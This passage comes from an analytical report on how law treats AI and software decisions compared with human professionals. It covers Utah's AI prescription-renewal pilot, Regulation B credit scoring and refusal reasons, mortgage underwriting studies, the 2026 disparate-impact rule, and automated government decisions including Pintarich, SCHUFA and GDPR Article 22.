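| Insurance | Malpractice cover | The company insures AI-related risks or self-insures |
| Referral | The doctor's judgement | Fixed rules, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |

In some ways the pilot is stricter than a licence. A doctor facing discipline has a right to a hearing, while a company in the pilot has no right to stay in it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm.

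The named physician is the weak point. In its answers to common questions, the state says that licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But in the renewals agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. So if the AI wrongly renews the woman's apixaban, the named doctor may face no discipline for it. She could still sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet settled whether the company is responsible as a doctor would be.

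Federal law is another problem, because Utah can waive only its own rules. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the FDA declined to comment on the renewals pilot and said it was outside the agency's purview. If both are right, Doctronic doesn't have to submit trial results for FDA review, which IDx had to do for IDx-DR.

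### Congress and Illinois

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. The bill would let an AI system count under federal law as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the system to prescribe, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it as a device. The bill creates no equivalent of the other duties that come with a licence, so states would have to supply them.

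By contrast, an Illinois law from August 2025 lets only licensed professionals provide mental health therapy and bars companies from offering it through AI. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

Under the Illinois law, a company could not sell a chatbot as therapy even if trials showed that it helped depressed patients more than the average therapist did. The law's supporters can point out that therapy includes noticing when a patient is suicidal and getting them help, and that an unlicensed person can't legally offer therapy either. But a ban also has a downside for people who can't get a therapist. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Utah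 has instead passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they can do with personal information. It has also authorised a second pilot for prescription renewals, this one for psychiatric drugs.

### Should measured performance earn a licence?

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that Utah has given "something that is not human a medical license", whatever people call it. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services.

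The best argument for licensing by performance is that nobody measures doctors this way. They pass exams, complete their training and may then practise for decades without anyone checking how often their prescriptions are right. A company can log every decision its software makes, and a regulator can test the software on thousands of cases before it treats anybody. It seems odd to reject software that has passed a good trial while accepting a doctor who has never been in one. Delaying approval also harms patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

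An exam is a better guide to a person than to software. Somebody who passes medical exams and completes hospital training can almost always also see that a patient looks ill, or realise that a question makes no sense, so examiners take these abilities for granted and don't test them. AI systems passed medical licensing exams years ago, but hospitals learned fairly little from this about how the systems would manage a patient. A regulator who licenses software on measured performance has to measure everything that matters, including abilities that nobody thought to put in the exam.

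A doctor who gets a licence is still the same person a year later, but a company can replace its AI model overnight, so a licence for the model would have to cover a particular version or require new tests after each update. The threat of losing a licence can deter a doctor but not software, so any deterrent has to act on the company or on a person inside it.

These objections are stronger against a general medical licence for AI than against permission for one task. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets is narrow enough to test in a randomised trial with a margin, and a company can be required to insure it and pay for its mistakes. The American Medical Association, according to Dinsmore, thinks AI is better used to support physicians than to replace them. The evidence from MASAI is strongest for that supporting role, but this is no reason to avoid a trial of whether refills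 still need a physician.

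## Credit: the loan officer, the scorecard and the machine-learning model

American credit law has covered decisions by both people and software since the 1970s, whereas medical licensing assumes a human professional and regulators have to work out where software fits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. Its detailed rules, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a formula makes the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer lending, writes and interprets those rules.

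Suppose a woman of 58 applies for a car loan. At a credit union, a loan officer reads her file and decides. A bank uses a scorecard, which awards points for things such as income and past payments and has a pass mark. An online lender uses a machine-learning model trained on past loans to combine hundreds of facts about her. All three have the same function, deciding whether she is likely enough to repay, but Regulation B doesn't permit all three to do the same things.

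### Two legal categories

Regulation B describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant "mechanically", according to the text on Lexaris. Such a system can qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions, which the Federal Reserve (2010) summarises. The lender must build it by comparing data on creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period. The system must serve a legitimate purpose, such as reducing losses from bad debts. The lender must develop and validate it with accepted statistical methods, and must revalidate it from time to time.

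Regulation B treats every other system as "judgmental", whether a person or a machine makes the assessment. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes a program that the mortgage lender Countrywide introduced in 1993. Its rules came from watching expert underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications. Software like that would probably count as judgmental, because nobody derived its rules from repayment data. A machine-learning model that its owner never revalidated would also be judgmental.

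### What each may do with age

BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that the distinction matters only for the use of age. A statistically sound system can use age directly, as long as applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many points for it as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a bank's data justify 10 points for people under 30, 25 for those aged 30 to 49, 35 for those aged 50 to 61, and 28 for anyone older. The bank must raise the last figure to 35, but it can still give a 25-year-old 25 points fewer than a 58-year-old solely because of age.

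The loan officer can't do that, because under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a judgmental system may use age only to assess another relevant fact about the applicant. The officer could ask whether the woman will retire before the loan ends and whether her pension would cover the payments, but could not refuse her because she is 58. If a bank uses a scorecard first and an officer afterwards, each stage follows its own rule.

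Here the software may use age in a way the loan officer may not, provided the lender has evidence to support it. This seems reasonable, since a validated scorecard shows how much age matters, while an officer has only an impression. But the evidence is about averages, so a careful 25-year-old still loses points because of how other 25-year-olds behaved.

### Duties that bind both

Neither kind of system may consider race, religion or sex, or use statistics about how likely a group is to have children and lose income. A lender that considers credit history must also consider any information the applicant offers to show that the history is misleading.

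That last duty is much easier for a person to meet. Suppose the woman writes that she missed three payments while she was in hospital. The officer can read the letter and decide whether to believe it. A scorecard can't assess the letter, so the bank needs a person or other software to read it. Lenders must also judge income from part-time work by the applicant's actual circumstances, not by group statistics. A loan officer does this anyway, but it goes against how a statistical model works. Lenders can comply easily under Regulation B by scoring the total income that the applicant states, without assessing how reliable any of it is.

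### Giving reasons for a refusal

A lender must notify a rejected applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under the rule quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, it is not enough to report that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually used. Giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so a letter can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

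The loan officer has to name the items in the file that he or she actually reviewed. This is simple to do but hard to check, because an officer who disliked an applicant's manner can write "insufficient income", and nobody can rerun the decision to find out whether that was the reason.

Suppose a scorecard's pass mark is 200 and a woman scores 185. The CFPB accepts two main methods of choosing the reasons for her denial. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

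| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 85 | 25 |
| Card balances | 35 | 50 | 15 | 52 | 17 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 32 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Income | 70 | 50 | None | 58 | None |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects card balances and length of residence, while the second selects payment history and card balances. Both letters are lawful, but the woman might respond to them differently.

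Unlike a scorecard, a machine-learning model usually doesn't give each factor a fixed number of points. Suppose the online lender's model puts the risk of default at 4% for someone with low card balances and a long-held job. High balances alone raise it to 5%, and so does a new job alone, but the two together raise it to 14%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. If we count balances first, they add 1 percentage point and the new job adds 9. If we count the job first, it adds 1 and the balances add 9. A common technique, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and gives each factor 5 percentage points.

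That is a fair answer when there are two factors, and the lender can list both. With hundreds of overlapping factors, two reasonable techniques may give different top four reasons, and the ranking can also depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. The reasons can also seem strange. The CFPB's comment requires a lender to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with repayment isn't clear to the applicant.

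A machine-learning model makes it harder to write an honest letter explaining a credit decision. However, the lender can rerun the model with a lower card balance and see whether the decision changes, which makes a dishonest letter easier to catch.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB dealt with these problems in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The second (CFPB, 2023) told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample refusal forms when those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused.

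The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The withdrawal removed the explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but lenders' duties changed less than this suggests, because the official comments on Regulation B remain. They still bar a lender from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender can't comply by simply ticking the closest reason on the form. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, also explains to consumers' lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

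### The same loans, judged by people and by software

Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, was in a good position to test whether software predicts repayment better than people. In 1995 it released Loan Prospector, a program that uses statistics on past mortgages to rate a loan "accept" or "caution".

Gates, Perry and Zorn published the comparison in 2002, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints the main results. The comparison covers nearly 1,000 loans that a large lender made in 1993 and 1994 and that Freddie Mac bought in 1995 as part of an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had rated each loan, and the researchers rated them again with reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of the software. They then checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by the middle of 2001. In the table,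 a delinquency rate of 1 is the average for all the loans.

| Ratings | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Software accepts, people say caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Both say caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |
| Software says caution, people accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |

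When the software and the people disagreed, the software was right far more often. With the 1995 version, loans that only the software accepted did as well as those both accepted, while loans that only the people accepted did about as badly as those both marked "caution".

Combining the rows makes the human result look even worse. The underwriters accepted 51.5% of the loans, and these had a delinquency rate of about 1.03, while the loans they marked "caution" had a rate of about 0.96. Their ratings were therefore almost no help to Freddie Mac in predicting who would fall behind. The 2000 version accepted far more of the loans, 87%, and those had a lower delinquency rate, about 0.70.

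The lead is too large to dismiss, but several things favoured the software. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which made it. By 2000 the company also had several more years of repayment data from the same period, so the later version may have benefited somewhat from hindsight. The sample included only about 70 loans that the 2000 version marked "caution" and the underwriters accepted. Most importantly, the lender had already approved every loan in the sample. Any hopeless applications its underwriters had spotted never became loans, so the study couldn't count those rejections in the underwriters' favour.

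Gates and colleagues also ran the 2002 applications through three versions of the software. The 1995 version accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83%. They treat this as evidence that better prediction widened access. It probably did, but a company can also raise its acceptance rate by tolerating more risk.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separate the effect of automating the work from the effect of changing the rules. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's larger rival, released its own software at about the same time, but the early versions mostly applied its existing manual guidelines. Freddie Mac's program used new statistical rules, and lenders sometimes found that it accepted borrowers whose debt payments took up as much as 72% of their income. Lenders tended to choose the program of the company they already sold loans to, so the researchers could compare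 the two groups of early adopters within the same ZIP code.

Lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's software made about 10% more loans that were large relative to income, and house prices rose faster where those lenders had a bigger share of the market. Automation itself saved only about four days per application. Fannie Mae's early software therefore did roughly what an underwriter did, only faster, while Freddie Mac's changed how much some people could borrow. Rising prices also make any lending rule look better, because a borrower who can't pay can sell the house and clear the debt. Gates and colleagues followed the loans they studied only to 2001, years before house prices fell.

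### Applicants who leave no record

Lenders find out whether an applicant would repay only if they make the loan. This selection problem affects nearly all comparisons between loan officers and models, as well as the models themselves, which learn from past loans.

Suppose 1,000 people with gaps in their employment applied to the credit union over several years. The loan officer approved the 100 who had convincing explanations, and 3 of them defaulted. A model trained on the credit union's records would estimate that 3% of people with employment gaps default. If 15% of the other 900 would have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 would be about 14%. A lender that replaced the officer with the model would start approving people the officer had been right to refuse.

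Missing repayment records can also hide an officer's mistakes. If the officer always refused people who had recently moved to the area, the records contain no such borrowers, and the model can't learn that they would have repaid. Regulation B's definition of a sound system doesn't solve this, because it calls for data on creditworthy and noncreditworthy *applicants*, while the repayment records cover only borrowers.

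Lenders can look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but these records leave out applicants whom every lender refused. A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the lender would normally turn down. If 500 of them borrow, 15% default and each default costs $5,000, the lender loses $375,000, partly offset by interest from the others. A big lender could afford that, and would learn whether its refusals were right.

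### Who gains when the model changes

A more accurate model doesn't help everyone equally. Suppose an old model estimates a 6% risk of default for each of 200 applicants, and the lender approves anyone under 7%. A new model separates them into 100 with a 2% risk and 100 with a 10% risk. The average is still 6%, but the first group can now get a cheaper loan and the second group is refused. If the second group contains more Black applicants than the first, the change widens a racial gap even though the new model is more accurate and doesn't use race as an input.

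*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, 2022) compared a traditional statistical model with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from switching to machine learning. The researchers attributed this mainly to the machine-learning model's greater flexibility in relating legitimate facts about borrowers to default, rather than to its working out their race from other facts. Removing stand-ins for race would therefore probably leave most of the gap. The data came from loans that lenders had made, so the study can't show how the machine-learning model would have treated people whom lenders had refused.

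Lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Philadelphia Fed, finds that measurable risk factors explain most of the gap. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors the researchers couldn't see explain at least some of it. Automated systems that don't consider race also approved minority applicants less often, because those applicants had lower credit scores on average and borrowed more relative to the value of the home. Unequal treatment by loan officers therefore now seems to matter less than unequal results from race-blind rules. The CFPB has just changed the law on unequal results.

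### Disparate impact after 2026

Disparate impact means that a rule which looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. Regulation B had recognised it as the "effects test" since 1977. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to stop using the idea, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB published a final rule on 22 April 2026 after rejecting about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the proposal.

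The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral factor is unlawful only if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed the first in Washington on 27 May. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects appeals and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients including lenders, so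 it probably has a commercial interest in lenders having to test for disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims.

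### A less discriminatory model that performs "comparably"

The old commentary on Regulation B let a lender keep a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet "as well" by less unequal means. For a credit model, this means asking whether another model would predict default about as well while refusing fewer people from the disadvantaged group. Such a model often exists, because many different models predict default about equally well.

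The test covered loan officers too, and Skanderson and Ritter (2014) discuss checking both scoring models and judgmental credit card decisions for disparate impact. But a lender can train a thousand versions of a model overnight and compare them, which it can't do with its staff, so in practice the demand to search for alternatives applies to software.

Suppose a lender has 80,000 white and 20,000 Black applicants and can make 56,400 loans.

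| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% | 58.5% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 48% |
| Expected defaults | 4.0% | 4.1% |

With the alternative, 1,200 more Black applicants and 1,200 fewer white applicants get loans. The lender has about 56 more defaults, which would cost it roughly $280,000 at $5,000 each.

Whether the alternative performs comparably depends on what "comparably" means. A lender can say that a 4.1% default rate is worse than 4.0%, so the alternative doesn't serve its needs "as well". A civil rights group can reply that the gap is too small to measure. If the lender estimated each default rate from a separate sample of 10,000 past loans, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.45 percentage points better for the alternative to 0.65 points worse.

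A non-inferiority margin, like those in the medical trials, would settle this. The alternative would fail with a margin of 0.5 points and pass with one of 0.7. Regulation B never set a margin. Without one, both sides can cite a small sample, the lender to say that it couldn't rule out a serious loss and a critic to say that there was no significant difference.

The lender also has to test the model it chooses on new data, because if it tries a thousand models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap, part of that small gap is probably luck.

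Under the 2026 rule, a lender that changes its model to approve more Black applicants also takes a legal risk, because it could face the claim that it chose neutral factors in order to advantage people by race. The lender could answer that it was only choosing between two accurate models and never considered any individual's race. Courts have had little time to consider how the new wording applies to this kind of search, and a cautious lender may stop searching.

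### How banks check their models

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bad model could cost the bank money. On 17 April 2026 they replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that people with enough expertise and independence challenge each important model, generally before the bank first uses it. They can benchmark the model against other models, which is useful when the theory behind it is hard to assess, as it often is with machine learning. They can also use outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares predictions with what happened. If the scorecard predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank might need to adjust or rebuild it.

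The guidance doesn't call for the bank to compare a model with the loan officers it replaced. It also doesn't apply to those officers, so a bank that followed it would know much more about its scorecard's mistakes than about its staff's. According to the guidance, though, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it.

The new guidance is also voluntary. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also rescinds 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

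The guidance covers the scorecard and the machine-learning model but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask the public for information about both, and until then each bank decides for itself what controls to use. A bank could therefore let an agent read the woman's letter about the hospital, check her bank records and decide on her car loan, without any supervisory guidance written for that kind of system. If the agent turned her down, the bank would still have to tell her the actual reasons.

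## When a computer's output counts as an official's decision

A bank can let an AI agent refuse a car loan without special permission, as long as it obeys credit law. A public official's power to decide, however, comes from a statute that names who holds it. If Parliament gives a decision to a minister and a computer makes it instead, a claimant can argue that nobody with the power to decide has done so, even if a clerk would have given the same answer.

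### Letting a computer use an officer's power

Legislators can settle in advance whether a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* lets an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", make benefit decisions that fall to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge. Nobody has to read the file for the decision to be valid. The section refers only to "a computer", so it seems to cover an AI agent as well as a program with fixed rules.

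Section 2 probably doesn't help the council in the Housing Benefit example, because the council decides those claims, not the Secretary of State. The council's agent would need authority from somewhere else. Even where section 2 applies, a lack of human oversight may amount to unlawful delegation, according to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

The department seems to have been reluctant to say that it used the power. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records the department's position that it did not make automated decisions and used automation only for rule-based processing steps. JUSTICE still found that automation was causing significant errors in many cases.

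Australian acts that let computers make decisions usually treat those decisions as made by a minister or the head of an agency. Drafters do this with a deeming provision, a rule that treats one thing in law as if it were another. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments seeking new legislation, requires express authority before a computer can make a decision under an act. It also requires the act to make a person, identified by job title, ultimately responsible. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a University of Technology Sydney submission to a Senate committee, reports that Australia had 46 provisions for computer decisions by 2024, many without safeguards.

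A deeming provision gives the claimant somebody to hold responsible, much as UNCITRAL's contract rules attribute an automated action to whoever uses the system. But it doesn't show that anyone considered what the statute required the minister to consider. This matters less with a rule-based program, because the officials who approved the rules have in effect decided every case in advance. With some AI systems, nobody can predict the result. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says that the machine then seems to stand between human agency and what the machine does.

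### Pintarich and the unread letter

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed a lump-sum payment with Pintarich and then typed some details into a template. A computer system used those details to produce a letter and sent it.

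In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described that figure as including interest. Celantano hadn't read the letter and hadn't meant to mention interest. He also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

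In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two still ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision to waive interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had sent the letter but had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the tax office to honour. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

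Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A letter from the tax office about a request it was handling would pass that test, unlike a tax demand from a dog catcher. Kerr compared the case with that of an officer who dictates a letter, signs it without noticing a mistake made in preparing it, and has still made a decision, even if it wasn't the one he intended.

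Kerr also thought the majority's definition was going out of date. Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only if somebody asked for a review. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and he doubted that cases like this one would stay rare.

The ruling does not establish that computers can't make decisions. The majority offered their definition as a general statement that may not fit every issue, and no statute had authorised a computer to decide about the interest. Neither Celantano nor the template system had considered the interest, so a provision like Britain's section 2 might not have helped Pintarich.

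Kerr still has the better answer on who should bear the risk. The tax office chose the template and could have read the letter, while Pintarich and his bank had no way of knowing it was a mistake. Under the majority's test, the best evidence of whether a decision exists is what an official was thinking, and the agency is much better placed to provide that evidence. Kerr's approach wouldn't have bound agencies to every misprint, because in some circumstances the law lets them treat a seriously flawed decision as void. The tax office chose not to make that argument.

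Eight years later, the Australian government tried to deal with mental processes by statute. Its 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people, let the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs for some of the agency's actions. As introduced, the bill covered actions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or forming "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent in Australian law for openly automating discretion. An amendment in July required the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill became law in August (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026).

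### Officials who can't change the answer

Pintarich received a computer's output, but no official had reached a conclusion. In other cases, an official's name is on the decision but a tool has effectively made it.

The NDIS agency plans to set people's support budgets with a tool called I-CAN. A staff member interviews the disabled person and the tool generates the budget. Under the plan the government announced in 2025, staff can't change the result and can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would do the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person makes a process less automated only if they have real power over the outcome. That must be right, since otherwise any system would stop being automated once a person typed in the answers.

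Australia's tool for assessing older people's care, introduced in July 2024, works in a similar way, and assessors must accept its results. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, has proposed a bill that would let people override computer-generated decisions. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework, which it began after the inquiry into the Robodebt welfare scheme.

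Italy's Law 132 of 2025 expects public authorities to use AI to become more efficient (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*). The same law limits AI to a supporting role and keeps a person solely responsible for each decision, though that person may have done very little to reach it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Organisations have a reason to say that their software only assists, because stricter rules often apply to automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract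 or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and the general method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

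In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a person's credit score, it makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The EU court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman who brought the case after being refused a loan could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

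Rudolf and Kovac (2024) examine the ruling as part of a study of automated decisions in public administration, where one office may score people and another may decide. The court didn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses 99 in 100 people with poor scores is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60 in 100 after looking at their bank statements may not be.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), followed in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In a benefits office, that could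 mean telling a claimant that the system would have recommended an award if her recorded wages had been £40 a week lower. American lenders can instead list the main reasons for a refusal. Under the ruling, a company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### One officer under five rules

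Suppose the council's AI system recommends whether to pay each claim and an officer makes the final decision. She approves 98% of the recommendations and spends less than a minute on each.

The official's 98% acceptance rate isn't enough to tell how well she checks the system's recommendations. Out of 1,000, she changes 20, and those could be all the wrong ones. But if 60 were wrong and she changed 20 at random, she would catch only about one mistake. The time she takes is better evidence, because nobody can read a claimant's letters and bank statements in under a minute. The council could test her checks by planting 50 wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many she catches.

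| Rule | What matters | The officer's case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether the decision is solely automated, or someone draws strongly on a score | Probably an automated decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether there is "meaningful human involvement" | Probably an automated decision, unless her checks turn out to be good |
| California's privacy rules | Whether the technology will "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Automated, unless she analyses the output and other relevant information |
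| Canada's directive | Whether the technology "assists or replaces" human judgement | Covered, however carefully she works |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system materially influences the outcome | High-risk, however carefully she works |

SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, while the council both runs the system and makes the decision. The worry about a gap in legal protection is weaker here, since the council can't blame anyone else. But European data protection regulators had already said, in guidelines finalised in 2018, that a token check by a person doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The person needs the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who almost always follows the system and hardly looks at the file is probably too close to a token check.

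The UK's 2025 Act replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision is now solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Unlike in the EU, an organisation can generally make such decisions without needing one of the three exceptions, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. It must inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

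California's rules apply to businesses, so they would cover the officer only if she worked for a lender there. An early draft covered any technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, including one whose output was a "key factor". ICLE, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that a basic spreadsheet could qualify. Under the final text, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The officer probably meets the first and third requirements but not the second, because she has no time to look at other information.

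Canada's directive for federal departments counts a technology as an automated decision system whether it "assists or replaces" an official's judgement, according to Custis, Walker and colleagues. The directive would therefore cover the system even if the officer spent an hour on each file. But for decisions in the two most serious of its four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. The department would name the officer, and somebody would still have to judge whether she was really deciding.

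The EU AI Act regulates the system more than the officer who uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must be meant for a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. A system that sorts scanned letters by date could qualify, but one that recommends refusing a claim almost certainly couldn't. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

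The *Pintarich* majority would probably accept the same officer's approvals as real decisions. The officer looked at each recommendation and reached a conclusion, however quickly, whereas Celantano never considered the interest. So one click can be an official's decision in administrative law and an automated decision in data protection law. These results are consistent because administrative law determines whether the award binds the council, while data protection law determines what the claimant can demand. This combination is the best one for the claimant, who can rely on the letter and also ask for a proper review.

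Tests of human involvement give an organisation an incentive to add the cheapest person who will pass, who may improve nothing. Canada's wording removes much of that incentive but also covers many harmless tools. A regulator that keeps the narrower wording should ask for evidence, such as the results of the planted-error test, instead of accepting a job description.

### Discretion, hearings and reasons

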